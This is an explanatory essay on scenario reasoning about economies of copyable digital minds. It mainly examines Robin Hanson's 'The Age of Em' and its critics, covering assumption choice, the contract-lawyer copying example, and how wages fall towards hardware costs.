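# Scenario Reasoning About Economies of Digital Minds and AI Agents

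## Scenario reasoning and the minds it is applied to

Scenario reasoning is a way of studying the future. An analyst assumes that some technology exists and then uses ordinary economics and social science to work out what kind of society would follow. Here the technology is a mind that runs as software, and the question is what work, wages and society would be like if people could copy minds the way they copy files. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, first tried to answer that in an essay, *If Uploads Come First* (1994), and gave his fullest answer in a book, *The Age of Em* (2016). Other writers have since applied similar reasoning to minds that, unlike those Hanson describes, are not based on scanned brains, including the AI systems that firms already use.

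### Scenarios, forecasts, stories and moral arguments

An example from Hanson's 1994 essay illustrates the method. A contract lawyer exists as software that costs little to copy, and somebody offers to pay for a copy. The original will keep her spouse, her paintings and her job, while the copy will start from scratch, except that it already knows contract law. If a lawyer's fees cover what the copy needs to live on, the original may well agree, and agree again when the next offer comes. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so a handful of lawyers willing to be copied can lower fees across the whole market. The copying stops only when fees reach the lowest level that any of these lawyers will accept.

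This argument is part of a scenario, a detailed, self-consistent description of a possible future derived from stated assumptions, so it does not require that anyone will ever copy a lawyer. Climate researchers use the word "scenario" in much the same way. The IPCC (2023), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, describes scenarios as resting on a coherent set of assumptions about driving forces such as prices and the rate of technological change, and calls them "neither predictions nor forecasts". Hanson told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he establishes each scenario by a set of "defining assumptions", which he holds fixed while he works out everything else.

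A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability or a date. "Software lawyers will probably do most contract work by 2060" is a forecast, and whoever makes it needs evidence about how soon copying will become cheap. The lawyer example contains no such evidence. A detailed scenario is also almost sure to be wrong somewhere. If it has a hundred independent details, each 90 percent likely, the chance that all of them hold is about 1 in 38,000. Hanson accepts this, and Fitch cites the book's own odds of complete accuracy as less than one in a thousand. Hanson responds that he almost never stacks several uncertain details to reach a further conclusion, so a reader can reject one and keep most of the rest. Whether a given scenario avoids such stacking matters more than its overall odds, and a reader can check it.

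In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, John Horgan asked Hanson whether *The Age of Em* was a prediction or a thought experiment. Hanson replied that the scenario may not happen, but that if the future deserves a hundred books of scenarios, any scenario with at least a one percent chance deserves one of them. He has also made stronger claims. In 1994 he called his scenario "rather likely", and in his summary of the book he wrote that the next era of history will likely arise from emulated brains, sometime in the next century or so. These are forecasts, and they may be right, but the reasoning about lawyers' fees doesn't support them.

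Fiction also describes imaginary societies in detail, and Hanson worries that readers who enjoy the detail and grow attached to it will find the premise more plausible, even though the detail is not evidence for it. In a scenario, each detail should follow from the assumptions, or the analyst should label it a guess. Hanson compares his work to economic history, where scholars try to describe a whole place and time and use theory where documents are missing, though he has fewer documents than they do. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that apart from having no plot or characters, his book differs from science fiction because "it makes sense at a detailed level". That is a bold claim for a book that covers so many fields, and he added that he hoped experts in each would say publicly whether he had applied their basic results reasonably.

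Moral argument is also separate from scenario reasoning. The claim that lawyers' fees would fall is about cause and effect, which economists call a positive claim. Saying that a government ought to forbid or subsidise the copying is a normative claim, which needs premises about what is good. Hanson told Klein that he was not advocating for the world he described, and told Gizmodo that people need to know what is likely if they do nothing before they can decide where to intervene. In the book, he does go on to judge his imagined world and recommend policies, but a reader can accept the derivation and reject the recommendations.

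### How the work developed

Hanson traces the worry about machines replacing workers to the economist David Ricardo, who in 1821 saw that machines able to do so directly could have dramatic effects on wages and population. In 1994, Hanson added the possibility that these machines would be copies of human brains. After nine years in AI research, he suspected that designing intelligence from scratch was one of the hardest tasks people could attempt, so they might learn to copy a brain well before they understood one. The consequences he describes include loans that pay for new copies, legislatures in which large families of copies vote, and workers seven millimetres tall who move about 260 times as fast as ordinary people and glow from the heat of their own brains.

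Hanson (1998) announced a first version of a formal treatment in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The 2001 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, sets the argument in a standard growth model in which machines can both help workers and replace them. The 2016 book then widened the subject from wages and growth to nearly everything else, including cooling pipes and swearing. Its main method, as Hanson states it, is to assume that brain emulations are cheap and then repeatedly apply standard consensus science, choosing each number because it seems most likely or is simple to work with. In a proposal posted by Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, he also planned to spend three years repeating the exercise for a world in which human-level AI comes from the steady accumulation of software tools.

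Holden Karnofsky began writing about the subject in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes, with a minimal case. *The Duplicator* assumes only a machine, borrowed from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes*, that instantly copies anyone who walks in. In its toy numbers, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, every ten units are enough to make one more duplicate, and people's ideas raise productivity by 5 percent. The next year, 110 people produce 1.05 units each, or 115.5 in all, and the larger population has more ideas. Karnofsky argues that economies once had such a loop, in which more output led to more people and more people led to more ideas, until richer families began to have fewer children, and that easy copying would restore it.

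His next essay, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (Karnofsky, 2021), replaces the machine with "digital people", detailed computer simulations of specific people living in virtual environments. He credits Hanson's book with inspiring much of the essay, but his emphasis is different, and productivity is only one of the five effects he discusses. Another is on social science. For example, someone curious about meditation could have a copy practise it for several years and take up the habit only if the copy liked the results. The third is control over surroundings, which could abolish hunger and disease or give a server's owner almost unlimited power over the people on it. The others are expansion through space, since digital people could live wherever computers run, and what he calls lock-in, where a ruler programs the virtual world to reset itself whenever someone else is about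 to take power.

Karnofsky finds the book overly specific in many places and does not expect a real world of digital people to resemble it much. The disagreement is about how much detail one can infer from a few assumptions. His own conclusions require only two assumptions, that people can duplicate minds and that someone can control what those minds experience, so they would hold even if he were wrong about many other details of the technology. But they leave out most of what an economist would want to know, such as who earns what.

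Academic economists now reason about AI in a similar way. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) assumes that AI becomes able to do all economically valuable work and that computing power grows without limit, then derives what happens to wages and incomes. He wrote it for a volume on the economics of transformative AI, which also includes Hadfield and Koh's (2025) chapter on an economy of AI agents.

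### Emulations, digital minds and AI agents

An emulation is a digital mind that engineers make by scanning a particular human brain and running a model of it. Hanson called it an "upload" in 1994 and an "em" in the book. He compares this to moving an old program to a new computer. One way is to study the program and write a new one that behaves the same. The other is to write an emulator, software that makes the new machine look like the old one, so the old program runs without anyone having to understand it. Emulating a brain would take cheap and powerful computers, scans fine enough to record the cells and their connections, and a model of how each type of cell processes signals. Hanson told Horgan that none of these was good enough yet but that all three probably would be within roughly a century.

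An emulation appeals to social scientists because it behaves like the person it came from. It gets angry, falls in love and cares about status, so what economists and psychologists know about people still applies.

A "digital mind" is any mind that runs as software, whether copied from a brain or designed. Karnofsky's "digital people" are a subset. In Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, he says they may be quite different from today's humans, but he reserves the term for entities that have moral value, human rights, and at least human-level skill in dealing with their surroundings.

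An AI agent is a trained AI system that pursues a task over many steps with little direction. One reason to redo Hanson's analysis for AI agents is that they exist, unlike emulations of people. But developers train agents rather than scanning them from people, so an agent may not want leisure, company or pay, and may not mind being switched off. An analyst who applies a scenario to AI agents therefore needs a new argument for any part that depends on human motives.

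All three are software, and most of the economics follows from that. The ability to copy them matters most. Shulman and Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* lists fast and exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, provided that there is hardware to run the copies. Each human lawyer takes decades to raise and train, whereas software that does a lawyer's work needs to be trained only once and can then be copied.

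An emulation's speed can also be adjusted. Hanson estimates in *The Age of Em* that the cost of running an emulation rises in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to about a million times human speed. An emulation at a thousand times human speed would experience almost three years in one calendar day, but each hour it experienced would cost about as much as an hour at human speed. A firm could therefore run emulations faster to meet a deadline, but this would not make the work cheaper.

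Storage lets an owner save a mind and restore it after an accident. Hanson estimates that emulations could afford an archive copy at least every five subjective minutes. Storage also allows short-lived copies, which do one task and then end or retire to a slower existence that costs less. A saved mind can travel over a network like any other data, so a worker can reach another city as fast as the network can transmit her. This also makes minds easier to steal, and the 1994 essay warns that if pirates took a single copy of a person, millions of copies of her might be forced to work in hiding.

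### Setting consciousness aside

Philosophers have not settled whether any of these minds would feel anything, but much of the analysis does not need an answer. Hanson reasons that a good enough model of a brain must act just as if it feels, because it acts like the original. The argument about lawyers' fees depends only on actions, namely that the lawyer accepts the offer, the copy drafts the contract and the client pays.

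Karnofsky believes that detailed simulations of people would be conscious. He imagines replacing the neurons in his brain one by one with electronic parts that send the same signals. His behaviour would never change, and he would never notice his experience fading. If he is wrong, he writes in the *Digital People FAQ*, his conclusions about productivity and social science would barely change, and the simulations would still believe themselves conscious and might still spread through space, but all of this would matter less.

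The conclusions that stay open are mostly moral. In his book, Hanson counts it in favour of his imagined world that so many of its inhabitants find their lives worth living, but that judgement fails if they aren't conscious. The same uncertainty leaves open whether ending a short-lived copy harms anyone and what rights a copy should have. A few predictions also depend on consciousness, though more on what people believe about it than on what is true. The first scans would probably destroy the brain, and a person who expected the copy not to be conscious would be unlikely to volunteer.

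The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that Hanson set the question of consciousness aside. Writing on Econlib (2016), he argued that a truly agnostic author would have given about half the book to the lives of biological humans, whereas Hanson gave them something like 2 percent. This objection does not undermine the derivation of wages, because whether wages fall does not depend on who has feelings. It does apply to Hanson's choice of what to describe, since the space a writer gives to different lives can show whose he thinks count, even if his reasoning never relies on consciousness.

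### The economics the method needs

The derivations use a few ideas from introductory economics. The first is marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. If ten lawyers draft 100 contracts a week and an eleventh brings the total to 106, her marginal product is six contracts. Under competition, her pay tends towards the value of those six contracts, because an employer would lose money by paying her more, and a rival would hire her away if she were paid less.

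A competitive price is the price that results when many sellers can supply the same thing and none can insist on more. Suppose running an emulated lawyer costs 3 dollars an hour in hardware and power, and anyone may offer her services. A firm that charges 10 dollars loses its clients to one that charges 4, and the price keeps falling towards 3.

A machine is a substitute if it replaces a worker's labour and a complement if it makes that labour more valuable. *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* uses the example of horses, which carriages made more useful and cars later replaced. One machine can be both at once, since a computer that takes over the filing replaces the clerk and makes the lawyer's remaining work more valuable. Hanson told Klein that when machines are very unlike humans, each is better at many jobs. Emulations are similar enough to humans to be close substitutes, and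 if they are much better at some jobs, they are probably better at most.

A subsistence wage just covers the cost of keeping a worker going, which means food and shelter for a human and mainly hardware and energy for software. The emulated lawyer's subsistence wage is therefore about 3 dollars an hour, regardless of a human lawyer's living costs.

Equilibrium is a state in which no actor could do better by acting differently, given what the others do. If a copy costs 3 dollars an hour to run and earns 50, somebody can profit by making another, so the economy is not yet in equilibrium. It gets there when one more copy would bring no gain. Hanson told Fitch that he describes the equilibrium of the new era, not the transition to it, because the equilibrium should be easier to understand. That is a sensible place to start, but people alive when the change comes would have to live through the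 transition first.

### The order of work

To build such a scenario, the analyst first fixes the assumptions, for example that copying is cheap and that nobody can do much to redesign the copied mind. The analyst then works out what follows, first for the lawyer's fees, then for her working hours, and then for where she lives and how her copies vote. Testing the scenario means changing one assumption at a time, perhaps by supposing a law that caps the number of copies, to see which conclusions change. Grading it means comparing the results with actual events, which is slow for emulations and quicker for AI agents. The last step is to adapt the scenario by replacing the lawyer with a trained AI agent and rechecking the reasoning for every step that held only because she had once been human.

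## Choosing the assumptions

Before drawing conclusions, the analyst has to choose which technology to assume, which of its properties to hold fixed, which period after its arrival to describe, and what to assume about law and competition. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that emulations are cheap, that people can copy them and change their speed but cannot usefully redesign them, and that they arrive while other kinds of AI are still far from human level. He describes the settled economy that follows, assuming competitive and lightly regulated markets. Each assumption supports different conclusions, so a reader who rejects one needs to know which conclusions depend on it.

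### The technology and what people can do with it

Hanson told Fitch that he tries to be contrarian about only one big assumption. Emulation is a standard idea in science fiction, and he applies standard social science to it, but combining the two is unusual. An analyst who assumed emulation, cheap fusion and a world government together would struggle to tell which assumption produced which result.

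The big assumption needs a threshold for "cheap." Hanson told Horgan that the age of em begins once emulations cost little enough to displace humans in almost all jobs. Suppose a human contract lawyer charges 100 dollars an hour. If an emulated lawyer costs 3 dollars an hour to run, clients switch. If the emulation costs 300, a client might rent it to meet an overnight deadline, but human lawyers keep their jobs and the book's larger conclusions don't follow.

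Copying lets the supply of workers grow as fast as factories can build hardware. Without copying, an emulated lawyer would be durable and possibly very fast, but there would be only one of her, so her fees would stay high. Adjustable speed mainly affects where emulations live. A human takes around a tenth of a second to react. A mind running a thousand times faster takes a ten-thousandth of a second, during which light travels 30 kilometres. Two such minds can talk without a noticeable delay only if they are within about 15 kilometres of each other, the figure Hanson gives. Minds running at human speed could be almost anywhere on Earth.

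Hanson assumes that nobody can redesign an emulation, because complex brains will remain poorly understood and engineers will manage only a limited set of tweaks. Emulated workers therefore keep a human psychology, and he can apply existing research on personality, teams or religion to them. If engineers could remove a worker's wish for leisure, or merge two workers into one, wages might still fall, but most of what he writes about love, status and friendship would lose its support.

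Hanson's book assumes that emulated minds can be enhanced only moderately, with IQ at most doubling. Peter McCluskey, who reviewed the book on his blog, counts this among the assumptions he finds most uncertain. He suggests that tweaks to an emulated bonobo might produce something smarter than any human, which would upset the scenario. He adds that such a world would probably be harder to analyse than Hanson's, so it makes sense to understand Hanson's first.

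In Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, changing the emulations' motives removes much of the sociology but leaves the labour-market conclusions in place. Caplan used a random number generator to pick five pages from the chapters on economics, organization and sociology, and reread them assuming that emulations are "robot-like" and belong to humans. He then saw no reason for copies of one person to form a clan, since they would belong to their owners' teams. They would also have little personality in the human sense and own nothing, leaving all wealth with humans. But he still agreed that few humans could earn wages in competition with them, and that firms could copy a whole productive team and so quickly displace weaker rivals.

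Hanson's scenario also requires emulations to arrive well before other human-level AI. He estimates that other AI will be less than halfway to human-level abilities when emulations arrive, which gives emulated workers a substantial period in which no other machine can do their jobs. If human-level AI came first, employers would have little reason to pay for emulated workers, and the em economy might never start. Hanson based his estimate on the median of experts' views about progress in various subfields of AI. In *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey objects that the median is a sensible guide if AI needs success in many subfields, but less so if success in one can make the others obsolete. He also expects clever emulations to speed up AI research. Even granting Hanson's other assumptions, McCluskey gives him about a 15 percent chance of being basically right on the timing, and trained AI has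 since moved far ahead of brain emulation. McCluskey nevertheless thinks the book would be valuable if emulations dominated the world for even one subjective decade, which would last less than four days at a thousand times human speed.

### The period, the law and the market

The period Hanson describes begins when emulations can displace humans in almost all jobs, and ends when the economy changes again into something he doesn't try to describe. It may last only a year or two of calendar time, though it would seem like millennia to fast emulations.

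The period an analyst chooses to describe affects even basic facts, such as who the emulations are. A company that has just spent billions on the technology wants workers it can rent out at once, so it would first scan highly productive people in occupations with many customers, such as law and software engineering. Soon employers would want people flexible enough to adapt to an unfamiliar world, and would turn to the young. An account of the first months would therefore describe successful fifty-year-olds, while Hanson describes the later equilibrium, in which most emulations remember at most a human childhood and have lived as emulations ever since.

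Hanson assumes little about law. He allows for many legal regimes, including ones that permit slavery, because his main results require only that people usually create an emulation when a job would produce a few times what the hardware costs. He thinks slavery would make little difference, since low wages would leave slave owners almost no profit. Worldwide limits on copying would have a large effect. If every government licensed only the same thousand copies of contract lawyers, for example, fees could stay well above running costs. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could prevent his scenario, but thinks it would require a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

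Where theory gives no answer and people have a custom that nobody fully understands, Hanson also assumes that the custom will continue in its most straightforward form. People swear today, for example, so emulations will probably swear too. The assumption matters more for property. Hanson hopes that humans who own part of the em economy will keep substantial wealth, partly because emulations would rely on the same legal and financial systems. In *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, Seth Baum (2017) finds this too optimistic. He argues that if emulations are so much smarter than humans and want profit so badly, they could surely trick or threaten humans into giving up their wealth. Anyone who wants to rely on Hanson's conclusion about human owners therefore needs an argument that the law will persist, separate from any argument about customs like swearing.

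### Likely values and simple ones

A scenario needs many more values than these, and for most of them the evidence doesn't clearly favour one option. Hanson's rule for such cases, quoted in Anders Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, is to choose the most likely option when one stands out. When several seem about equally likely, or he can't tell which is likelier, he tends to choose the one that is easier to analyse. For example, he assumes digital, highly parallel hardware because he thinks emulations will probably run on it. He gives competitive markets as an example of an assumption chosen for simplicity.

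Hanson defended simple scenarios in a 2013 blog post, *Rah Simple Scenarios*. Even if a major war is likely in the next century, he writes, an analyst may do better with a baseline without one. The analyst can then easily add a war between India and Pakistan, or between China and Taiwan, and see what each changes. If the baseline already included the first war, the second would be harder to define and study. Economists start from competitive markets more for this kind of reason than because they think such markets are typical. Hanson compares this to looking for lost keys under a lamppost. The keys are probably elsewhere, but the lit area is a good place to plan a search of the dark.

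Choosing the simplest assumption when none stands out as most likely can bias the result, even when the analyst follows the rule honestly. Suppose the law on copying digital lawyers could take four forms: a tax on each copy (30 percent likely), free copying (25 percent), a cap on numbers (25 percent) or a ban (20 percent). None stands out, so the analyst assumes free copying, the simplest, and concludes that fees fall to the cost of running a copy. Free copying is a reasonable starting point, but the conclusion is probably wrong, because fees stay higher under the other three forms, which together have a 75 percent chance.

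Errors from choosing simple assumptions won't cancel out. Free copying, light regulation and many competing firms are all simple because supply-and-demand analysis handles them well, and they all push wages down towards running costs. A scenario with a dozen such choices will look more like an economics textbook than the likely future does. Simplicity also depends on who is choosing. A political scientist might well find it easier to analyse a world in which one ruler owns every copy, because it has a single decision-maker and no prices to work out. Hanson sees that simplicity can't be the only test, since the easiest future to analyse is one in which an asteroid has killed everybody. He also wants some features chosen because they matter to the question, and others because they are much more likely than the alternatives.

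Baum sees Hanson's own tastes in the scenario. The book spends several pages on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. Hanson has promoted these markets for years, and Baum finds that the discussion has little to do with emulations and reads more like advice for society today. Emulations might still use prediction markets, but a reader should ask whether Hanson chose each assumption because it is likely, because it is simple, or because he likes it, and should try changing the last two kinds first.

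### One detailed world or several contrasting ones

Most professional scenario planners write several scenarios at once. In the standard method, for which Hanson cites a 1995 article by P. J. H. Schoemaker, they look for the main axes of uncertainty and write a few contrasting stories that together cover a wide range of outcomes. The simplest common version has two axes with two extremes each, which gives four scenarios. For the emulated lawyer, the axes might be copying laws, which could be strict or loose, and hardware, which could be expensive or cheap.

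The number of possible worlds grows quickly as planners add parameters. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on risks from AI, puts the limit for reasoning through every combination at about four to six parameters. It describes one study with more than 15 million combinations and another, on European competition law, with 486, which ended up covering most of its parameters one at a time. Considering parameters separately can miss interactions between them. For example, someone might prefer human-level AI to arrive in twenty years rather than five, but prefer five if making it safe turned out to be easy.

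For *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), the UK's Government Office for Science used five uncertainties: how capable AI is, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. It scored each from 1 to 5, which allows 3,125 combinations, and wrote up five. For example, "AI Disappoints" scores 1 for capability and 4 for safety, and "Unpredictable Advanced AI" scores 5 and 1. The office left out new government policy so that officials could try their own ideas in each scenario. It also deliberately left out any largely favourable scenario, so the number of scenarios that go badly doesn't indicate how likely a bad outcome is.

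The Centre for Future Generations, a policy institute, used a more mechanical method for a set of AI scenarios that it completed in April 2025. It began with 25 parameters and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can speed up AI research at least threefold, which gave 512 possible sets of answers. The institute discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten typical worlds. For instance, it discarded an arms race between the United States and China without automated AI research, because it thought governments would not treat AI as such a priority without rapid gains. It also dropped worlds in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It said it did this because misuse was more relevant to policy, not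 because such worlds were unlikely. This biases the selection, much as Hanson's preference for simplicity does.

Contrasting scenarios suit somebody who has to choose a policy now and wants one that would work in different futures. A minister deciding whether to retrain lawyers would learn more from five rough scenarios than from one detailed one, because the policy might work in three and fail in two. Comparing scenarios also shows which questions are worth forecasting, namely those whose answers would change the choice. But a planner with five or ten scenarios to describe can't say much about any of them. A single baseline is better for an analyst who wants to know how cheap copying would affect wages, then cities, then families, because each step has to be worked out from the one before. The analyst can still explore alternatives later by changing one assumption at a time.

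Both methods risk the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a story more likely because it has more detail. Sandberg reports that scenario planners reply that their stories make sense only as a set and that nobody should believe any one of them. Hanson can't use that defence because he offers only one scenario.

Hanson writes that his approach "seems taboo among many professional futurists today". Baum, reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, doubts this. He says some futurists may dislike single scenarios, but in his experience they are open to a wide range of approaches and have no reason to reject this one. The work of the Centre for Future Generations gives Baum's view some support. The Centre lists Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, a single detailed timeline written in 2021, among the models for its own ten or so scenarios, and took early ideas from it about which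 parameters to track. Hanson may also differ less from scenario planners than he suggests, since he wrote in 2013 that when he thinks hard about the future, he is usually drawn to something very much like scenario planning.

### Whether a far-fetched premise is worth the effort

A more basic objection is that some premises don't deserve this much work. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) criticizes ethicists who debated immortality and mind-reading machines on the basis of early nanotechnology. Nordmann says such arguments begin with a technology that is merely possible and end by treating its consequences as urgent, dropping the "if" along the way. One of his examples starts from the fair point that if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the cure was like murder, and concludes that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder.

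Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, has two complaints that bear on scenario work. The first is that people treat what the laws of physics allow as something engineers can build. He cites the minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let paralysed patients spell out words. Spelling speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 in 2006, and the minutes extrapolated this to the speed of natural speech by 2020. His second complaint is that ethical concern is scarce, so people who worry about incredible futures have less concern left for present problems. One present problem he mentions is electrical brain implants, which were already changing patients' moods.

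Sandberg thinks the first complaint partly fits *The Age of Em*. He writes that Hanson spent too little effort on showing that emulation is plausible, so the book looks a bit too much like what Nordmann was attacking. But Sandberg believes someone could make a fairly strong case for emulation, and he gives two reasons for studying this premise in particular. The first is that neuroscience and economics constrain a world of copied brains more tightly than a world of AI designed from scratch, so there is more to say about it. The second is that the central economic argument, that growth could be radical once people can turn capital almost directly into labour, holds for both emulations and AI.

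Hanson argues that nobody knows which disruptive technologies will come or when, so researchers should define many conditional worlds, apply standard theory to each, and leave the odds to betting markets. This is why he holds that a one percent chance is enough to justify a book about a scenario. He also expects his analysis to be useful beyond the exact world it describes. He thinks it will usefully inform at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10 percent whether they hold or not. He offers no calculation for these guesses, but they are the right kind of number to ask for, because a scenario that helps only if every detail comes true would hardly be worth writing.

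Nordmann's argument is strongest against conclusions stated without the assumptions they depend on. Hanson keeps the assumption of cheap copying explicit when he derives lawyers' fees from it, and Nordmann doesn't object to that. He accepts improbable cases as thought experiments, provided that people take them seriously enough to learn from them but don't believe them. But Hanson also recommends subsidies to bring emulation sooner. That recommendation needs evidence about how likely and how beneficial emulation would be, which the derivation doesn't provide.

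The argument from scarce attention is weaker. How much attention a premise deserves depends on the stakes as well as the odds, and people often misjudge the odds. One of the premises Nordmann called incredible was Nick Bostrom's suggestion that intelligent machines might exist within fifty years. Seventeen years later, the UK government published scenarios of highly capable AI to help its officials plan.

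### An assumption sheet for *The Age of Em*

An analyst can help readers remember that a conclusion is conditional by listing each assumption beside the conclusions that depend on it. The sheet below labels an assumption "scope" if it is a choice about what to study, "likely" if it is the value Hanson thinks most probable, and "simple" if it mainly makes the analysis easier.

| Assumption | Value | Reason | Conclusions that depend on it |
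|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of emulations | Low enough to displace humans in almost all jobs | Scope: this is the technology under study | Humans lose most wage work |
| Copying | Exact copies wherever there is spare hardware | Likely: emulations are software | Wages fall; clans form; firms train one worker and copy her |
| Speed | From about a millionth to a million times human speed, at proportional cost | Likely: the hardware is highly parallel | Fast minds must live close together; speed marks status |
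| Redesign | A limited set of tweaks | Likely: brains remain poorly understood. Also simple: human social science still applies | Love, religion, friendship and rivalry look familiar |
| Other AI | Less than halfway to human level when emulations arrive | Likely, on Hanson's reading of expert opinion | Employers want emulated workers; the era lasts long enough to study |
| Period | The equilibrium, before the next great change | Simple: a transition is harder to analyse | Most workers come from scans of the young; institutions have had time to adapt |
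| Law and markets | Strong competition, light regulation, no global limit on copying | Simple: supply and demand applies | Wages settle near running costs; growth is very fast |
| Unexplained customs | They continue in their most direct form | Likely: they probably exist for some reason | Emulations swear |

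## Working out wages and population when workers can be copied

Most of Hanson's other conclusions rest on the contract lawyer example's result that copying continues until pay falls to the lowest level any able lawyer will accept. He argues that this level would be close to the cost of running the hardware.

### One lawyer and a loan

The lawyer in Hanson's essay doesn't particularly want more people like herself, and agrees to be copied only if the copy would earn enough for some minimum standard of living. Someone has to pay for the copy's hardware, but it doesn't have to be a gift. If lawyers earn well above the minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its computer and still be glad to exist while it repays the loan.

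Suppose contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and a copy pays $10,000 a year for power and loan instalments on its hardware. One lawyer thinks a copy would need another $20,000 to have a good enough life, so she agrees to be copied as long as lawyers earn at least $30,000. She may dislike the competition, but refusing won't protect her fees if other lawyers agree. Copies multiply until pay falls to $30,000. If another equally able lawyer would be content with only $2,000 beyond the cost of power and hardware, her copies will keep multiplying until pay falls to $12,000.

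By then there are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large share are copies of one woman. Many of the lawyers who worked before copying began have lost their jobs. It would make no difference if a thousand others refused to work for less than 50,000.

The same reasoning applies to trades in which no emulation is trained. If the pay would cover a copy's minimum and the cost of learning the trade, lenders can fund copies to learn it. This takes longer, because people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues. Hanson also expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

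### Testing the premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. Copying is cheap.
2. At least a few able workers accept low pay.
3. The supply of hardware can expand.
4. Nobody effectively prevents copying.

In a mailing-list exchange, the writer Damien Broderick pointed out that an emulation might need an expensive supercomputer, or might fit into a brain the size of a grain of sand. Hanson (1998) replied that the prediction of subsistence wages is the same either way. He is right that competition pushes emulations' pay towards the cost of their hardware, whatever that cost is. But whether emulations displace human workers does depend on the cost, since human lawyers lose their work only if the hardware costs less than they do.

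The premise that workers will accept low pay is stronger than it sounds, because it has to hold for only a few people, who can then be copied. Hanson agreed in 1994 that few people who would make productive emulations would work for subsistence wages, but engineers are more likely to find some who would as they scan more people. In the book, Hanson estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages fall to no more than about four times the cost of hardware and utilities. If that cost is 10,000 dollars a year, almost all workers would earn at most about 40,000 dollars. There would be up to a million combinations of person and adjustment, and each trade needs only a few that are both excellent at the work and content with low pay. The round numbers are a judgement, but the conclusion doesn't depend closely on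 them, since scanning a few hundred more people would cost little compared with the wages at stake.

A reader of Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, argued that he had set wages too high. The book at one point puts them at about double the hardware cost, but the reader thought they should equal it, because any copy could leave its clan and undercut the others. Clans might try to stop this, but in a passage that Caplan reproduced on Econlib, Hanson assumes that emulations "have not organized to avoid competing with each other". A clan that did organise could charge more only in trades where no other clan could do the job.

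If factories could not make more hardware, perhaps because of a power shortage, copies would bid against one another for the existing machines. Rents would rise until the copied lawyers were again left with just enough to make the work worth accepting. A copied lawyer might earn 90,000 dollars and pay 88,000 of it in rent. She would be as poor as before, but the gains would go to hardware owners instead of clients. Human lawyers could still make a living at 90,000, so the expansion of hardware matters more to humans' jobs than to the copies' standard of living. In the very long run, expansion must slow down anyway. Bostrom (2004) points out in *The Future of Human Evolution* that even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light would gain resources only in proportion to roughly the square of time, whereas a population of copies can keep doubling.

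The argument would fail if governments prevented copying, a possibility that Hanson and Hughes (2006) debated online. James Hughes, a bioethicist, had called the 1994 scenario a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson answered that wages can stay far above the cost of making a copy only if the law prevents the vast majority of copies from existing. Hughes accepted that regulation would reduce the number of copies and did not mind, because he thinks that only existing people have rights. He compared such regulation to compulsory schooling laws, which made children less profitable to have. He also proposed a maximum working week of 50 hours and a rule that every emulation spend at least 30 percent of its processing time on itself.

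Hanson found it hard to imagine that regulation could raise wages more than tenfold, since the reward for evading a rule grows with the gap it creates between regulated and unregulated wages. If the unregulated wage were one dollar a year, he supposed, the regulated wage would be at most ten dollars, still tiny by human standards. But a tenfold increase would greatly improve the lives of the copies. In the lawyer example, it would raise pay from 12,000 dollars to 120,000, more than lawyers earned before anyone copied them. Whether the increase could last depends on how well governments can enforce a limit on copying.

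### The wage formula

Hanson put the result into a formula in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* For each type of job,

wage = cost of hardware and running it + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + premium needed to attract a second competitor.

Suppose it costs 1 million dollars to train one lawyer, whom a firm then copies. Each copy works for one year, and its hardware and running costs are 10,000 dollars. Ignoring the premium, each of 100 copies must earn 20,000 dollars, half of which repays the training. With 10,000 copies, each has to repay only 100 dollars, so the wage is 10,100 dollars.

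The premium exists because training is a sunk cost. Suppose one clan has already trained a lawyer and another is considering it. If the second clan does, both will cut their prices towards 10,000 dollars to avoid losing clients, and neither will recover the million dollars it spent on training. A clan that foresees this stays out unless the trade pays a premium. With the same illustrative numbers, competition is also more wasteful in small trades.

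| Lawyers the market needs | Wage if one clan trains a lawyer | Wage if two clans each train one and share the work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20,000 dollars | 30,000 dollars |
| 10,000 | 10,100 dollars | 10,200 dollars |

If workers can be copied, common jobs should pay little more than the cost of hardware. Rare jobs should pay more, although much of the difference would go to whoever financed the training. Talent would stop earning a premium, because the best contract lawyer runs on the same hardware as a mediocre one and can be copied as many times as employers want. Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers relative to janitors than they do today, because lawyers would no longer cost more.

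The hardware cost of an hour's work can fall too. A copy that works for eight hours and then ends uses a third as much hardware per working hour as one that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen. Hanson therefore expects short-lived copies to do most of the work.

### More pay in total, less for each worker

Suppose 1,000 contract lawyers earn 100,000 dollars each, or 100 million in total. If low fees bring in enough business for 20,000 copies earning about 10,000 each, total pay doubles to 200 million while each worker's pay falls by 90 percent. If there is work for only 5,000 at that pay, total pay halves. In a single trade, total pay rises only if the amount of work grows by a larger factor than pay falls. Hanson's claim is about the whole economy, where copies that find no legal work can enter other trades and add to output there. Estimating how fast total income would grow would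 take a formal growth model.

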